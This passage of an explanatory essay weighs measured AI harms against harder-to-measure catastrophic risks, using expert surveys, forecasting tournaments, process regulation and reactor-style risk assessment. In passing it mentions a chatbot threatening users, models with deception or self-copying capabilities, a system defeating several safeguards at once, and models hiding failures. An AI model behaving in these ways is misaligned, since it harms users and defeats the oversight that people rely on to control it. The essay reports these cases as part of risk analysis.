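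The example may also overstate the case for the measured harm. The error *e* is in the estimate of what the work would achieve, and it can be much larger than the error in measuring the harm. Campaigners may know exactly how much water a data center uses but not whether the developer would build it in the next county if they blocked it. If *e* is 3 instead of 0.5, the best estimate for the measured harm under the narrow prior falls to 1.2, slightly below the estimate for the vague risk.

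However, the formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If estimates of AI risk are inflated, the foundation should correct *x* before using it. With the wide prior, it would have to cut the vague risk's estimate from 30 to about 5 for the two problems to come out equal.

A foundation can rank the measured harm first and still have reason to fund the vague risk. If each doubling of the work on a problem does as much good as the last, the best division of effort is proportional to the best estimates. Under the narrow prior, the measured harm should get two-thirds of the effort and the vague risk one-third. Under the wide prior, the vague risk should get 84%. So even a foundation that is right to favor the measured harm could be giving the vague risk too little if it gives it only 5%.

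### How small a probability justifies action

Price uses the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. A break-even analysis can show how high the probability must be to justify a precaution. For example, a $1 billion precaution that would fully prevent a $10 trillion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.01%.

This partly answers the complaint that the probabilities are unreliable, because officials only need to know whether the risk is above the bar. The tournament's median estimates of 3% and 0.38% differ by a factor of eight, but both are far above 0.01%. But the superforecasters who gave figures close to zero might put the risk below even that.

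Price adopts the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that institutions should decide which mistakes they most want to avoid. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe should bear the heavier burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

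The two burdens fit different policies. A false alarm does little harm if the proposal is to fund research or require developers to have a shutdown plan, so the emergency room is the better comparison. Banning a technology that many people want to use would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it makes sense to ask for better evidence first.

Price also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster justifies action at any probability, anyone can demand any precaution by describing something terrible enough. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disasters are far from tiny, but this relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

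The formula also shows that exaggerating a claim doesn't make it more persuasive if its error grows in proportion. Suppose someone claims that work on a problem would save 30 million lives, but that figure has a typical error of 10 million. Even with the wide prior, the best estimate is only about 1,030 lives.

### When a demand for evidence delays the evidence

Officials who wait for strong evidence may also make that evidence harder to obtain. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks only because those risks are hard to study. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect.

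Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Lawmakers may find little evidence of a danger because the companies they want to regulate had no incentive to collect or publish it.

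Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" is too strong, because although the danger was real in these cases, officials sometimes act on dangers that never arrive, as the US government did when it vaccinated people against swine flu in 1976.

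A strict standard of evidence doesn't reliably favor measured harms, because a determined opponent can always ask for more evidence than exists. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, opposed action on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it, although auditors had been measuring bias in algorithms for years.

Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information.

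They list 15 such measures, none of which requires an estimate of the probability of disaster. Developers would register their most capable models, let independent experts assess the risks, document any procedures for shutting a model down, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. Governments would also set up institutes to study AI risks.

This information could be valuable because it could change which harm the foundation favors. Suppose research reduced the error for the vague risk from 10 to 2. If the estimate stayed at 30, the formula's best estimate under the narrow prior would rise from 1.3 to 6.8, well above the measured harm's 2.6. If the new estimate were only 2, the best estimate would be 1.2, and the foundation could favor the measured harm with more confidence.

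Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that the largest companies have already promised to adopt several of the most demanding ones. The second is that process rules will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

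They are less convincing about costs. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it, and large companies' promises are weak evidence of what a smaller developer could afford. A process rule can also produce very little information, as New York City's law on hiring software did. One of the 15 measures addresses this by letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had adopted it.

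### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

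Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that they knew well. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something as serious as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections and once assuming that they would adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

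The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new protections | Practical protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI conflicting with human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

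The experts also gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with practical protections, the same as dangerous capabilities, so a measured harm can be large. This estimate is among the weakest in the study because only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, fewer than for any other risk.

A rough calculation suggests it is not absurd, though. Suppose data centers' electricity use rises steadily from 448 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 945 in 2030, as the United Nations University's water institute expects. They would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours over the five years after 2025. The resulting emissions would do about $320 billion of damage, assuming 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (roughly the world average) and $190 of damage per ton (the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate). AI's share of the damage would pass $100 billion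 if it accounted for just under a third of the electricity.

However, this damage would spread across the world and over many decades, and few people would call it a catastrophe in the everyday sense. One expert made a similar point about jobs. If 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

The top category also has no upper limit. It includes both a $100 billion loss and the death of everyone on Earth, so two risks that each have a 12% chance of catastrophe can have very different expected harms. Dangerous capabilities could plausibly lead to something much worse than the category's minimum, but environmental harm from AI probably could not within five years.

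For premise 4, how much effort can reduce a risk matters more than how large the risk is. The experts expected practical protections to cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points each for dangerous capabilities and competitive races, both of which are hard to measure. These reductions were among the largest in the study. If the experts are right, more work on hard-to-measure risks could do a lot of good. But Saeri and colleagues note that the highest-rated risks had the most room to fall, and they did not ask what the protections would cost.

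### Why the tournament's numbers are lower

The 2022 tournament produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

| | What counted as a catastrophe | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, on dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | 21.5% |
| Tournament's AI experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 0.35% |
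| Tournament's superforecasters | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity | 0.01% |

The definitions probably explain much of the difference. Since 1900, the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, AIDS and COVID have each killed more than a million people, but no war or pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity, which today would be about 800 million people. The tournament also didn't count financial losses.

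Results also depend on who takes part. Only 20% of the 826 invitees whom Saeri and colleagues could track completed the survey, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to respond. Each expert also rated the risks they specialized in. In the tournament, the AI experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, but the AI experts gave a probability 35 times as high.

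That doesn't show that the superforecasters were right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on those questions.

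Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants might give higher probabilities today. But misjudging the speed of progress does not mean they were also wrong about whether people can keep AI under control.

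### Acting without a measurement

Surveys like the Delphi study are a fairly cheap way to compare risks that nobody can measure, and they record the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. The main drawback is false precision. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% range of 16.9 to 26.4% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. That range reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not the possibility that such experts share a mistake.

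Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, a reasonable guess at the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the evidence supports only 1 side in 6, which Lohn calls *belief*. As many as 4 sides in 6 could have stars, which he calls *plausibility*.

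An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% probability could mean very different things.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The probability is the same in both rows because the evidence for extinction is a quarter of all the evidence. The case for funding research is much stronger with the second expert, because there is more left to learn.

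This method can also create false precision, since experts have to put numbers on their ignorance. The results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets the experts' answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remainder as ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32%. If the analyst treats it as belief that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief in a catastrophe is only 3 or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that such rules can give paradoxical results and that analysts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability.

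Engineers often use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. The best-known early example is the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400. No commercial American reactor had melted down, so a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started with how often pumps, valves and operators fail. The team traced the combinations of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

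The hardest part is finding failures that happen together. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 100 years, and two backup systems each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million per year. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fire disables both backups, the chance of a disaster rises to about 11 in a million per year. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire of this kind, which damaged cables to several safety systems.

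Critics objected that WASH-1400 presented its results too confidently. Its summary compared the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

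WASH-1400 was still useful. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but it found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. An assessment can therefore identify the largest sources of risk even if its final number is unreliable.

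A similar assessment of AI could show whether better monitoring or a better shutdown procedure would do more to reduce the risk of losing control. Evaluators can already provide failure rates for some components. But nobody has a complete list of the ways to lose control, and a capable system might defeat several safeguards at once. A final figure such as 1 in 50,000 would look more scientific than a survey answer but depend on just as many guesses.

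Past deaths caused by AI are not a reliable basis for estimating extinction risk. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Rules that don't require a probability estimate avoid this kind of false precision, although legal thresholds for computing power or casualties can be arbitrary in other ways. The main drawback of such rules is that a government can't use them to decide how much to spend. They also work best when the required action is cheap. A legislature can require incident reports without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, but it can hardly justify stopping the development of a valuable technology without some idea of the probability.

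| Remedy | What it offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | A quick comparison of many risks | Experts may share a bias, and averages look more exact than they are |
| Belief and plausibility | A way to separate evidence from ignorance | Results depend on how analysts combine answers |
| Reactor-style assessment | The steps where protection would help most | It is slow and can miss whole routes to disaster |
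| Process rules | New information without a probability | Paperwork, weak enforcement and no guide to spending |

Governments could use these remedies together. Incident reports could supply some of the failure rates that a reactor-style assessment needs, much as maintenance records did for pumps and valves. Experts would still have to estimate the chance of failures that have never happened or that a model has hidden.
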